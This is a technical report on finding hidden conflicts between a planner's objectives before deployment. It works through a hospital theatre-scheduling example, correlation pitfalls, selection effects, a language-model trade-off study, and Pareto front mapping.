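# Finding hidden conflicts between a planner's objectives before it is deployed

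## What a hidden conflict between objectives is

Most decisions serve more than one aim. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water through winter and spring, while people on the shore want the lake kept low enough not to flood. Multi-objective optimisation is the study of such problems. Its practitioners look for plans that do well on several measured quantities. When no plan is best on all of them, they work out how much worse a plan must do on one to do better on another.

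Two or more objectives are in conflict when no available plan brings each of them to the level it could reach alone, or to the level someone requires. The conflict is latent, or hidden, when it does not appear in the plans and situations examined so far. Even years of records can show no sign of a severe conflict. It then appears after deployment, when a more thorough search or an unusual week forces a choice that nobody had faced before.

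### The working vocabulary

A planner is a system that searches over possible plans or policies and picks the one that scores best on its stated objectives. A program that draws up a hospital's operating lists is a planner. (A policy is a plan in the form of a rule, which fixes what to do in each state of affairs that may come up.)

An objective is a measured quantity that the planner has to raise, lower or keep above a floor, such as the weekly hours of emergency surgery. Many objectives are proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for something people care about but cannot measure directly. In an example from the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, a municipality receives money to improve "the quality of urban life". Officials cannot measure that directly, so they aim for a 10% cut in average travel time from home to work and a 70% cut in the time between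 a fire alarm and the brigade's response. Choosing a proxy can itself involve a trade-off. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) treats the choice as a problem with two objectives, because a metric that follows the real target closely may be slow to register a change.

A plan is feasible if the available resources, actions and rules allow it. For example, if a hospital has 100 staffed operating theatre hours in a week, a plan for 90 hours of surgery is feasible, but a plan for 110 is not.

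One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A week with 60 emergency hours and 40 planned hours dominates a week with 50 and 40. Neither the 60/40 week nor a 40/60 week dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of feasible plans that no other feasible plan dominates, so a plan on the front can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. If the 60/40 and 40/60 weeks both use all the available theatre time, both are on the front.

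Optimisation strength is how far the planner can search, given its budget, skill, range of actions and quality of information. A program that compares three million draft timetables applies much more of it than a clerk who compares three.

The Principia Cybernetica Web reserves the word "conflict" for disputes between two or more decision makers and calls the objectives of a single decision maker "competitive". Engineers mostly ignore this distinction, and this report also uses "conflict" for a single planner's objectives.

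### A hospital with two kinds of surgery

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. A hospital's planner divides theatre hours between emergency and planned surgery. Let C be the staffed capacity, normally 1, which stands for 100 theatre hours a week. Let u be the share of those hours that the hospital actually uses, and s the share of the used hours that goes to emergencies. Then

emergency output E = C·u·s

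planned output P = C·u·(1 − s)

and the planner has to raise both. In past plans u ranged all the way from 0 to 1, because lists started late, patients cancelled and theatres stood empty. The split s hardly moved. Managers kept it between 0.4 and 0.6 out of habit, though nothing in the rules stops them from choosing any value from 0 to 1.

Five plans from that history, all with C = 1, look like this:

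| Plan | u | s | E | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Moving from plan 1 to any of the others raises both outputs. This follows from the formulas. Increasing u raises E at the rate C·s and P at the rate C·(1 − s), both of which are positive. Increasing s raises E at the rate C·u and lowers P at the same rate. Adding the two outputs gives E + P = C·u, so the split does not affect the total.

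Once u reaches 1, the total is fixed at 1, so any gain in E reduces P by the same amount. Either output could reach 1 alone, at s = 1 or s = 0, but no plan brings both to 1. The objectives therefore conflict, and they did throughout the years when both figures were improving.

### Conflict, harmony and independence

The standard vocabulary for how two objectives relate comes from Robin Purshouse and Peter Fleming, control engineers at the University of Sheffield. In *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives* (2003), they describe two objectives as in conflict when a change to a solution improves one and worsens the other, and in harmony when the change improves both. They also note that both relationships can occur between the same two objectives in a single problem.

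*Identifying Correlations in Understanding and Solving Many-Objective Optimisation Problems*, by Chugh, Gaspar-Cunha and colleagues, formally defines conflict by comparing pairs of solutions from a set the tester chooses. There is evidence of conflict between two objectives if the set contains a pair in which one solution is better on one objective and worse on the other. There is evidence of harmony if the set contains a pair in which one solution is better on both. Conflict is total when every pair is conflicting, and harmony is total when every pair is harmonious.

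The remaining relationship is independence, where the two objectives do not depend on each other. A designer may then be able to divide the decisions between the objectives and optimise each separately. If the hospital also wanted to shorten the queue in its car park, and nothing about the car park affected the theatres, the queue and E would be independent.

The five hospital plans form ten pairs. Six are harmonious (plan 1 against each of the others, plan 2 against 4, plan 3 against 5) and four conflict, so neither harmony nor conflict is total. If the full history spreads evenly over u from 0 to 1 and s from 0.4 to 0.6, about 88% of all pairs of past plans are harmonious. If only the plans with u = 1 are kept, no pairs are harmonious and conflict is total. This difference comes entirely from the set of plans, since the objectives and formulas are the same in both calculations.

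Under these definitions, one conflicting pair is enough for "evidence of conflict". A tester learns little from finding one, since almost any long record will contain a pair in which one figure rose a little and the other dipped. The definitions also take no account of size, so a loss of one theatre hour counts the same as a loss of thirty. A useful report on a conflict therefore has to state where among the plans it occurs and how large the loss is.

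A finding of independence needs even more care. In *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships*, Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin (2025) plot two objectives from a problem with three. The pair conflicts over the lower half of one objective's range and is harmonious over the upper half. A rank correlation (a single number for how consistently two objectives put the solutions in the same order) mixes the two halves together, so an analyst who relied on it would easily conclude that the objectives were unrelated. On their account, a finding of independence rules out a relationship that holds across the whole set of solutions, but there may still be trade-offs in part of it.

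### Why the record and the front disagree

A correlation between two objectives shows whether they conflict only among the solutions used to calculate it, and only if "conflict" means the prevailing pattern among those solutions. Correlation is nevertheless a common test for conflict. *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimisation in Neurotrajectory Prediction* (2023) calls it well known that positively correlated objectives are not in conflict and negatively correlated ones are. The hospital's records would easily pass this test, but it would be wrong to infer that the objectives don't conflict among the plans a good planner will choose.

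It goes wrong because past hospital plans differ mostly in u, the amount of waste, which moves both outputs in the same direction. The plans on the front, which are the best feasible ones, have no waste, so they can differ only in s, which moves the outputs in opposite directions. The correlation in the record therefore reflects how the hospital used to vary its plans. If managers had experimented freely with s, the conflict would have been obvious even in half-empty theatres.

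With only two objectives, any two plans on the front with different results conflict, whatever the other feasible plans are. Each plan must be better than the other on one objective, because otherwise one would dominate the other, and the dominated plan would not be on the front. Two objectives are free of conflict only if the front has a single result, which is best on both. A tester therefore needs to know whether the front has more than one result, and how far apart the results are.

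*Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* (2013) gives a textbook-style example with the same structure, in which a single decision variable x determines two quantities to be minimized. While x is below 0, raising it improves both. Between 0 and 2, raising it improves the first quantity and worsens the second. A search that starts at −5 and runs out of budget at −1 finds no conflict, and every solution it has tried is worse on both quantities than one it has not reached.

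With three or more objectives, two of them can be harmonious on part of the front, because a third may keep the plans there from dominating one another. *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) presents such a problem. When its first variable is at most 0.5, the first two objectives are identical. Above 0.5, a second variable divides an amount between them, so raising one lowers the other. A tester who sampled only the part of the front where the first variable is at most 0.5 would see real Pareto-optimal plans and still miss the conflict.

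Some researchers have therefore stopped using correlation to grade conflict. *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* (2026) sorts its test problems by how sharply the front bends from one segment to the next, on the grounds that rank correlation often fails to capture how objectives conflict. The shape of the front is a better guide than correlation, but using it requires already having a front. Bending also measures how complicated a trade-off is, rather than how much of one objective must be given up to improve the other. The hospital's front is a straight line, yet every hour gained on one objective loses an hour on the other.

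The harder a planner optimises, the sooner it reaches the front. Suppose the hospital's planner draws plans at random from the historical range and keeps the one with the largest total output E + P, which equals u when C = 1. If u is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one draw, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for 99. At u = 0.5 both outputs can still double, but at 0.99 they can rise by only about 1% before any further gain in one reduces the other. The conflict exists however many plans the planner draws, but it starts to limit the planner as the search improves.

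A weaker planner can still have conflicting objectives, and a designer who has found acceptable behaviour may not have seen all the options. Hayes and colleagues criticise the usual routine, in which an engineer adjusts a planner's reward until its behaviour looks acceptable, because the engineer sees only a few of the possible ways of weighing the objectives. They cite work on a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. A first study combined the two aims into a single score and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining them and found better policies.

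### Four ways a conflict stays hidden

Slack is waste or unused capacity whose removal improves several objectives at once, and it hides conflict until it is gone. The move from plan 1 to plan 4 raises E from 0.25 to 0.60 and P from 0.25 to 0.40, so an observer could fairly call it good for everyone. A benchmark in *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) gives a simple example. A solution is a string of n zeros and ones. Two objectives reward the same value in each of the first n − k positions and opposite values in each of the last k, where k is the degree of conflict. With n = 10 and k = 2, a search that starts with the first eight positions all wrong can make eight improvements in a row that raise both scores. From then on, the two scores add up to 18, and changing either of the last two positions moves one point from one objective to the other.

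Some conflicts appear only when three or more goals are combined. Suppose the hospital must also set aside theatre hours for training surgeons, and that emergency surgery, planned surgery and training each require 0.4 of normal capacity. Any two fit within capacity because they need 0.8, but all three need 1.2. Planning researchers call these three goals a minimal unsolvable subset, meaning that no plan can meet them all, but removing any one makes it possible to meet the rest. A tester who checked every pair of goals, but not all three together, would find no conflict.

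Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues print a list of 19 solutions, each with three scores, that shows the same pattern in data. Every pair of objectives exceeds 50 together in at least four of the solutions, and no solution exceeds 50 on all three. The pairwise rank correlations are −0.30, −0.33 and −0.33, too weak to raise an alarm by the authors' own threshold of −0.5. (They describe all 19 as non-dominated. If higher scores are better, as the example suggests, that is not quite right: the solution with scores 91, 48 and 99 beats the one with 88, 20 and 73 on every count, and four others are dominated too. The three-way pattern survives without them.)

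A conflict may also appear only in a rare situation. Suppose the hospital requires E to be at least 0.5 and P at least 0.4. In a normal week, the two floors add up to 0.9 against a capacity C of 1, so a competent planner meets both with ten hours to spare. Then influenza keeps a fifth of the theatre staff at home, and C falls to 0.8. No choice of u and s can now meet both floors, and even the best planner falls ten hours short. Requirements engineers call a situation in which otherwise compatible goals cannot all be met a boundary condition. Records from a year in which C stayed at 1 would not show this conflict.

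A conflict is hardest for a tester to find when the quantity that suffers is not among the listed objectives. Hayes and colleagues describe wind farms in which the operator turns the upstream turbines slightly away from the wind so that their wake misses the turbines behind. The farm may produce more power, but the misaligned turbines suffer higher loads on their components. An operator who recorded only power would see an improvement and miss the conflict. In the hospital, the missing quantity may be the unused hours. The planner treats 1 − u as waste, but the staff use some of that time to clean a theatre, absorb an operation that overruns, or rest. A planner that drives u to 1 removes all of that time, and even a thorough test of E and P will not detect the loss.

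These can combine. If emergency surgery, planned surgery and training each have a floor of 0.3, all three fit in a normal week. In the bad week, when C is 0.8, any two still fit but all three do not, so the three floors conflict only then. If the hospital already missed its floors often because its theatres were half empty, people would blame the failure on waste.

### What the tester writes down first

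Whether objectives conflict depends partly on what people require. The hospital's objectives are compatible in a normal week with floors of 0.5 and 0.4, but not with floors of 0.6 and 0.5. Someone who sets the floors after seeing the results can make almost any planner pass. So before running any test, the tester should write down the objectives, their units, their floors, and the size of loss that would count as serious.

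According to guidance on transport appraisal from the University of Leeds, broadly stated aims, such as less noise or better access, can be used to rank strategies but not to tell whether any of them is good enough. That requires a threshold, such as no more than 68 decibels at the front of a house, or every resident without a car being within 30 minutes of the nearest superstore. The guidance adds that thresholds need careful definition if they are to be realistic.

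For the hospital the list might read as follows.

| Quantity | Stands in for | Unit | Floor | Serious loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency output E | urgent patients treated in time | 100 theatre hours a week | 0.50 | more than 0.05 |
| Planned output P | shorter waits for planned surgery | 100 theatre hours a week | 0.40 | more than 0.05 |
| Unbooked hours C·(1 − u) | cleaning, overruns, rest | 100 theatre hours a week | none set; record only | for the staff to decide |

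The second column is included because theatre hours are a proxy, and a plan could fill them with short, easy cases while urgent patients waited. The third row is a quantity the planner has not been instructed to protect. Recording it takes little effort, and it is the only row in the table that can reveal a conflict with something that is not a listed objective.

Each objective should be scored separately. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot has one combined score, it can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have almost eliminated the chance of breaking the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then disagree with how the robot weighed the risk to the dog. Hayes and colleagues also object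 to leaving such judgements to engineers. A government might be the right judge for a reservoir, and for the operating theatres it is presumably the people responsible for both waiting lists.

The last column shows losses that the floors allow. With full theatres, moving s from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers P from 0.50 to 0.40. Both floors still hold, so a check against the floors alone would pass the change. But planned surgery loses ten hours a week, twice the loss the hospital had said it would regard as serious.

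## Measuring correlation between objectives

A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that summarises how two objectives vary together across a set of plans. Its value depends on which plans the tester includes, so it is best to compute it over a broad sample and again over the plans that score best, then compare the results.

### The procedure

1. Draw a large sample of feasible plans. Vary every decision the planner will control, over the whole range the rules allow.
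2. Score each plan on every objective separately. Reverse the sign of costs, so that a higher figure is always better.
3. For each pair of objectives, compute the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients (explained below).
4. Rank the plans by the score the planner will use. Keep the best half, then the best tenth, then fewer still, and compute the coefficients again for each of these top slices.

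The sample has to be large because step 4 discards most of it. Even when two objectives are unrelated, a Pearson or Spearman coefficient computed from n plans varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten plans and about 0.10 for a hundred. A tester who wants a hundred plans in the top tenth must start with a thousand.

### What each coefficient detects

The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the plans follow a straight line. For each plan, the tester takes the distance of E from its average and the distance of P from its average, and multiplies the two. The coefficient is the sum of these products, scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

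r = Σ(Eᵢ − Ē)(Pᵢ − P̄) / √(Σ(Eᵢ − Ē)² · Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)²)

In the five hospital plans listed earlier, both averages are 0.41. Plan 1, the half-empty week, contributes 0.0256 to the sum of products, and the other four plans together contribute −0.0068. The total is 0.0188 and the denominator is 0.0652, so r is about 0.29.

To compute the Spearman coefficient, the tester ranks the plans from lowest to highest on each objective and takes the Pearson coefficient of the ranks. The result is 1 if one objective always rises with the other, even if the relationship is curved. For the five plans, the Spearman coefficient is 0.2.

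The Kendall coefficient is the share of pairs of plans in which one plan is better on both objectives, minus the share in which each plan is better on one. The five plans form six harmonious pairs and four conflicting ones, so the coefficient is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It is the closest of the three measures to the pairwise definition of conflict given earlier.

Chugh and colleagues constructed 30 solutions to a two-objective problem. The solutions lie on a curve, and in any pair, the one that is better on one objective is worse on the other. The Kendall coefficient is correctly −1, while the Pearson coefficient is −0.91. They recommend Kendall when the relationship may not be linear. Both rank coefficients ignore the size of a gain or loss, but Pearson takes size into account, so one unusual plan can dominate it.

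All three coefficients are sensitive to bad plans. Removing plan 1 changes the hospital's Pearson coefficient from 0.29 to −0.40, Spearman from 0.2 to −0.6 and Kendall from 0.2 to −0.33. Four or five plans are far too few to rely on, but bad plans have the same effect in a sample of any size.

### The hospital, slice by slice

Take again the hospital's full record, with u spread evenly from 0 to 1 and s, independently, from 0.4 to 0.6. Capacity C stays at 1. If s is written as 0.5 + d, the outputs become

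E = u/2 + u·d

P = u/2 − u·d

The term u/2 moves both outputs in the same direction and the term u·d moves them in opposite directions, so the sign of the correlation depends on which term varies more. The Pearson coefficient is (V − W)/(V + W), where V is one quarter of the variance of u and W is the variance of s multiplied by the average of u².

Over the whole record, V is 0.0208 and W is 0.0011, which gives a correlation coefficient of 0.90. If the tester keeps only plans with u of at least 0.9, V drops to 0.0002 because u varies little among them, while W rises to 0.0030, and the coefficient becomes −0.87. Because u equals E + P, this filter keeps the plans with the highest total.

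| Plans kept | r, with s from 0.4 to 0.6 | r, with s from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.90 | −0.14 |
| u at least 0.5 | 0.46 | −0.81 |
| u at least 2/3 | −0.01 | −0.92 |
| u at least 0.9 | −0.87 | −0.99 |
| u = 1 | −1 | −1 |

The Kendall coefficient behaves the same way. It starts at 0.76, because about 88% of pairs in the full record are harmonious, and falls to −1 when u is 1.

The third row shows how a single cut-off can mislead. A careful tester might keep the best third of the plans, find a coefficient of almost exactly zero, and report that the objectives are independent. In that slice, the two sources of variation cancel. Depending on the cut-off, the coefficient can fall anywhere between 0.90 and −1, so the procedure uses several cut-offs.

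Extrapolating from the first row gives a badly wrong forecast. The straight line that best fits the whole record passes through the average plan, at E = P = 0.25, and rises by 0.90 in P for every 1 in E. Suppose the hospital wants 70 emergency hours a week, ten more than any plan in its record. The line predicts 65 hours of planned surgery as well, a total of 135 hours in theatres staffed for 100. With 70 emergency hours, the hospital can have at most 30 hours of planned surgery. The line mostly reflects changes in u, but a plan with more than 60 emergency hours also needs a larger s than any in the record.

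For the last column, the tester follows step 1 and lets s take any value from 0 to 1. The coefficient is slightly negative over all plans and falls to −0.81 in the top half. So most of the false reassurance in the first column comes from sampling plans that reflect the managers' habits, which the planner will not follow.

The mistake matters because analysts act on these figures. Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues treat a Kendall coefficient above 0.5 as a sign that two objectives could be merged into one. The coefficient for the hospital's full record is well above that threshold. If its managers merged E and P into one total, the planner would score every split equally, so a full week with no planned surgery would score as well as any other full week. But Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues apply their threshold to solutions that no other known solution dominates. On such a set the hospital's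 coefficient is −1, so the rule would correctly keep the objectives separate.

### The same reversal in living things

Biologists have long faced this problem, because animals also divide limited resources between competing uses. *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects*, a review of insect movement, describes their standard account, the "Y-model", in which an insect acquires resources and allocates them between flight and eggs. If insects differ more in how much they acquire than in how they allocate it, flight and egg production correlate positively, even though every unit used for one is unavailable for the other. Acquisition corresponds to u in the hospital example, and allocation to s. The review also mentions figs and the wasps that pollinate them, where the expected trade-off between producing seeds and producing wasps appears only after researchers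 control for each fig's resources.

*No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) pooled 20 estimates from studies that observed birds' natural clutches and 58 from experiments that changed the number of chicks in a nest. Parents with larger natural clutches survived better, but adding chicks to a nest lowered the parents' survival. Measured as the change in the log odds of survival for a proportional increase in clutch size, the effects were +0.39 and −0.27, and neither 95% interval included zero. Measured per egg, neither effect was clearly different from zero, though the two still differed from each other.

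The likely reason is that healthy parents in good territories both lay more eggs and live longer, so differences in quality mask the cost of reproduction. An experimenter who changes the number of chicks breaks the link between parent quality and brood size. A hospital tester can do the same by fixing u and varying only s. Comparing two simulated plans that each use 80 hours, one split 40/40 and the other 50/30, shows the exchange rate, which does not show up in years of ordinary records.

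Winder and colleagues also found that the trade-off was small. In their projections, it hardly affected a bird's lifetime success until researchers enlarged the brood beyond the species' normal range. A tester who finds a negative correlation has therefore established that a trade-off exists, but still has to find out whether it is big enough to matter.

### When the top slice gives a false alarm

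Selecting the best plans can also create a negative correlation between objectives that do not conflict. Suppose the hospital moves planned surgery to a separate site with its own theatres and staff. E and P can each take any value from 0 to 1, and neither affects the other. If past plans are spread evenly over the square of possible values, the correlation is zero. The plan with E = 1 and P = 1 is feasible and best on both objectives.

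Now the tester keeps only the plans with E + P of at least 1.5, which are the best eighth. A plan with E = 0.6 is kept only if P is at least 0.9, whereas a plan with E = 1 is kept if P is at least 0.5. So among the kept plans, those with low E tend to have high P. These plans fill a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Within it, E and P each have a variance of 1/72 and their covariance is −1/144, so their correlation is −0.5.

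A stricter cut-off doesn't help, since every cut-off from 1 up to just below 2 leaves a triangle of the same shape and the same correlation of −0.5. In the original hospital, however, the coefficient keeps falling towards −1 as the cut-off rises. This difference doesn't always separate real conflicts from false ones. If two independent outputs follow normal distributions with equal variances, their correlation in the top tenth by total is about −0.71, and it keeps falling as the slice narrows. Even outputs that correlate at 0.5 overall have a correlation of about −0.33 in the top tenth.

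A tester can compare the measured correlation with what selection alone would produce. For normal data with an overall correlation of 0.90, the correlation within the top tenth by total should be about 0.53. In the hospital's top tenth it is −0.87, which is a good reason to suspect that selection isn't the only cause. The comparison is only rough when the data are far from normal.

Another option is to slice on one objective at a time. Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997), in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*, worked out what such a slice does to normal data. They were concerned with risk managers, who often divide market records into calm and turbulent days and conclude that correlations "break down" in a crisis. If ρ is the overall correlation between x and y, and A is a slice chosen by the value of x alone, the correlation inside the slice is

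ρ_A = ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)·Var(x)/Var(x in A))

ρ_A always has the same sign as ρ, and is zero when ρ is zero, but its size can be very different. With ρ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.23 in the top tenth of x and 0.04 in the tenths just above and below the median, although the relationship between x and y is the same throughout.

Boyer and colleagues checked this on daily changes in the German and Japanese exchange rates against the dollar from 1991 to 1998, which have a correlation of 0.504. The measured correlations rose and fell across the ten slices as the formula predicts for a constant relationship, and only one fell outside the 90% range. They add that other evidence suggests correlations change over time. But a weaker coefficient in the top slice is not, by itself, evidence that two objectives have begun to diverge.

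Slicing on one objective removes the false alarm in the two-site hospital, where the correlation stays at zero for any slice chosen by E alone. It also weakens the warning of the real conflict in the original hospital. There, about a tenth of the recorded plans have E of at least 0.45, and among them E and P correlate at −0.08. Normally distributed data with an overall correlation of 0.90 would give about 0.65 in the same slice, so the drop is informative, but −0.08 on its own would not cause concern.

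Neither kind of slice can prove a conflict, so the tester settles the question by looking for a plan that is close to the best known value on both objectives. Such a plan exists at the two-site hospital. With shared theatres, the best value on each objective is 1, but the two values never add up to more than 1, so no plan comes close to 1 on both.

### Relationships that change along the way

A single coefficient for the whole range can also average out a conflict that exists in only part of it. In the example from Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues described earlier, two objectives conflict over half the range but look independent overall.

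In a simplified version, the cancellation is exact. Solutions lie at equal steps along a symmetrical V, so one cost falls as the other rises to 0.5, then climbs as the other keeps rising. The two costs conflict on every pair of solutions from the left arm and agree on every pair from the right. Among pairs with one solution on each arm, they agree as often as they conflict. All three coefficients are zero for the whole V, although Kendall's is −1 on the left arm and 1 on the right.

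After computing the overall coefficient, the tester should divide the range of each objective into a few bands and recompute the coefficient within each band. A band is a slice on one variable, so the result of Boyer and colleagues applies here too, and differences in the coefficient's size between bands mean little. A change of sign deserves attention if the bands hold enough plans. A scatter plot would have shown the V immediately. Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues use one as the last step of their method, after computing the coefficients.

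Their experiments also show why independence in the ingredients of a problem is a poor guide to conflict among good solutions. In each problem, a solver packs a selection of 1,000 items into a knapsack with limited capacity, and each item has a value on each of four objectives. When they drew each item's four values independently, the search still found about 900 solutions per problem that no other solution dominated, because the items compete for the same space. When each item's four values rose together, the search found about three. That is too few for a meaningful correlation, but the small number is itself a sign that the objectives agree.

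Dividing the range into bands still compares only two objectives at a time, so it can miss the three-way conflicts discussed in a later section.

### Gradients as a local measure

The smallest possible band is a single plan. A gradient is the list of rates at which an objective changes as each decision changes, measured at one plan. For the hospital, with decisions u and s and capacity C = 1, the gradients are

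for E: (s, u)

for P: (1 − s, −u)

Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the dot product, s(1 − s) − u². It is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. It is also a local version of covariance, because if the decisions u and s vary slightly and independently around a plan, with the same variance, the covariance of E and P is the dot product multiplied by that variance.

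At u = 0.9 and s = 0.5 the dot product is 0.25 − 0.81 = −0.56. The negative value means that a small step along the gradient of E alone, which raises both u and s, would lower P. Both objectives can still improve together, because raising u from 0.90 to 0.95 with s held at 0.5 lifts both outputs from 0.45 to 0.475.

Unless two objectives' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some small change would improve both, but the rules may not allow it. At u = 1 they don't, because capacity blocks any increase in u. Only s can still change, and increasing it raises E at a rate of 1 and lowers P at the same rate. A tester therefore has to remove the blocked directions before comparing gradients.

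The sign of the dot product also depends on the units. If the hospital records s in percentage points instead of fractions, each objective's rate of change along s becomes a hundred times smaller. The dot product at the same plan changes from −0.56 to about +0.25, even though the theatres have not changed. One remedy is to divide each decision by the range over which the planner can move it, so that one unit of u or s covers its full range. A positive value at one plan still does not rule out a conflict at better plans. At u = 0.4 and s = 0.5 the dot product is +0.09 in the original units, but the objectives conflict at u = 1.

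### A test on language models

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, asked whether measurements that take little compute can predict, before training, which objectives a language model can improve together. They used a training method with a weight w between 0 and 1, where high values favour helpfulness and low values favour a second objective, such as honesty. One model can serve both objectives if they are compatible, but otherwise someone has to choose a weight.

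They took two measurements. The first, the conflict rate, is the share of answer pairs in the training data for which the two objectives favour different answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and each has a score on each objective. They describe such disagreement as the source of conflicting gradients, but the conflict rate measures only the disagreement. Apart from ties, 1 − 2 × (conflict rate) is a Kendall coefficient over those pairs.

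The other measurement is a Pearson correlation. A reference model, trained to imitate good answers but not yet optimised for the two objectives, writes one answer to each of 400 prompts. An automatic grader scores each answer on both objectives, and the tester correlates the scores. Like the coefficient that misled the hospital, this one covers the full sample. Because each answer is to a different prompt, the correlation can also be high just because the model handles some prompts better than others.

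Helpfulness was the first objective in each of the seven pairs. Four pairs came from HelpSteer, a dataset scored by people, and three from UltraFeedback, which was scored by GPT-4. Tsoi and Dönmez trained for verbosity in both directions, so there are eight rows.

| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | all |
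| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | all |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | two of five |
| HelpSteer: more verbose | −0.16 | 0.23 | 0.9 only |
| HelpSteer: less verbose | 0.16 | 0.77 | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | none |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 0.16 | none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | none |

On HelpSteer the measurements did well. Correctness and coherence, with high correlations and few conflicts, improved along with helpfulness at every weight. At w = 0.1, for example, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Shorter answers, with by far the highest conflict rate, produced a plain trade-off. At w = 0.1 the answers became much less verbose and helpfulness fell to 0.573, while at w = 0.8 helpfulness rose to 0.696 and the answers became wordier than before. The correlation of 0.16 gave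 little hint of this, so the conflict rate was the better guide for that pair. (The count for complexity is probably too harsh. The printed averages show helpfulness slightly above its starting value at all five weights, so the count of two presumably leaves out gains too small to distinguish from noise.)

The measurements failed to predict the training results on UltraFeedback. The correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.88 and fewer than a fifth of the pairs conflicted, yet every trained model scored worse than the reference on the second objective at every weight. Truthfulness fell from 0.602 to between 0.419 and 0.507.

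Much of this result, which resembles the hospital's reversal, came from how the models wrote their answers. The reference model's answers averaged 234 words. The trained models' answers averaged between about 600 and 970, and around nine in ten or more of them contained a repeated four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez had the same models answer again with a penalty on repetition. The HelpSteer scores barely changed. On UltraFeedback, the answers became 59% shorter on average, and the trained models' scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on both objectives.

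With repetition under control, honesty and instruction-following improved together with helpfulness at every weight, as expected from the measurements. Truthfulness fell from 0.595 in the reference model to between 0.543 and 0.574 in the trained models, even though they were all more helpful. So two of the three failures look like false alarms caused by the scoring, and one may be a real trade-off despite a correlation of 0.81. Tsoi and Dönmez are cautious about the cause, since the second round of answers differed in wording and content as well as length, and the same grader scored both rounds. They call for an independent evaluator.

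They also tried to test the conflict rate directly by training the part of the system that represents the second objective only on pairs where the objectives disagreed. For instruction-following, this nearly produced a trade-off. The subsets also differed in size and composition, so the result does not isolate the effect of disagreement.

The study trained each model only once, with a single random seed, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary across repeated runs. Some of the gains are small. Honesty, for example, rose by less than 0.02 in the second round. The HelpSteer and UltraFeedback models differed in their starting point (Llama-2-7B and Alpaca-7B, respectively) as well as in who scored their data, so the study can't show that human scoring made the measurements work. The seven pairs show that a high correlation can precede a failure, but they are too few to estimate how often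 it does.

In another experiment in the same work, Tsoi and Dönmez trained six models on helpfulness and harmlessness, varying the weight between the two from 0 to 1. Each increase in the weight made the average answer more helpful and more harmful, so the Kendall coefficient between helpfulness and harmlessness across the six trained models is −1. They report neither of the early measurements for this pair, so it is unclear whether a tester could have seen the conflict before training the models.

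## Mapping the Pareto front and testing how it shifts

Tsoi and Dönmez drew a rough map of the Pareto front between helpfulness and harmlessness by training six models with different weights on the two objectives. A tester can map the front for any planner whose plans can be scored before anyone carries them out. The map shows how much of one objective the planner must give up for each gain in another, which a correlation does not show.

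The procedure has four steps.

1. Optimise each objective alone, and tabulate what happens to the others. The result is called a payoff table.
2. Fill in the front between those ends.
3. Read off the exchange rate between the objectives at several points along the front.
4. Change an assumption about which plans are available, and map the front again.

### The payoff table

For the hospital at normal capacity (C = 1), with the split s free to take any value, the payoff table is:

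| The planner maximises | E | P |
|---|---|---|
| E alone | 1 | 0 |
| P alone | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how far an objective falls when the planner pursues only the other one. Here both fall from 1 to 0. If managers keep s between 0.4 and 0.6, both fall only from 0.6 to 0.4. The loss looks mild because the managers' habit keeps the planner from moving s outside that range.

Ties can make the table show a conflict that doesn't exist. At the two-site hospital, where emergency and planned surgery have separate theatres and staff, a planner that maximises E alone has no reason to prefer one value of P to another. Its software may return E = 1 with P = 0, and do the reverse when it maximises P. The resulting table is identical to the one above, although the two objectives don't conflict. Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*,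 note that the best plan for a weighted sum of objectives may be only weakly Pareto optimal. This means that no other plan is better on every objective, but another may be equally good on some and better on the rest. Optimising one objective alone gives the others a weight of zero, so the same limitation applies. To avoid it, the tester first finds the best E, then holds E at that level and maximises P, and does the reverse for the other row. At the two-site hospital, both rows then show E = 1 and P = 1.

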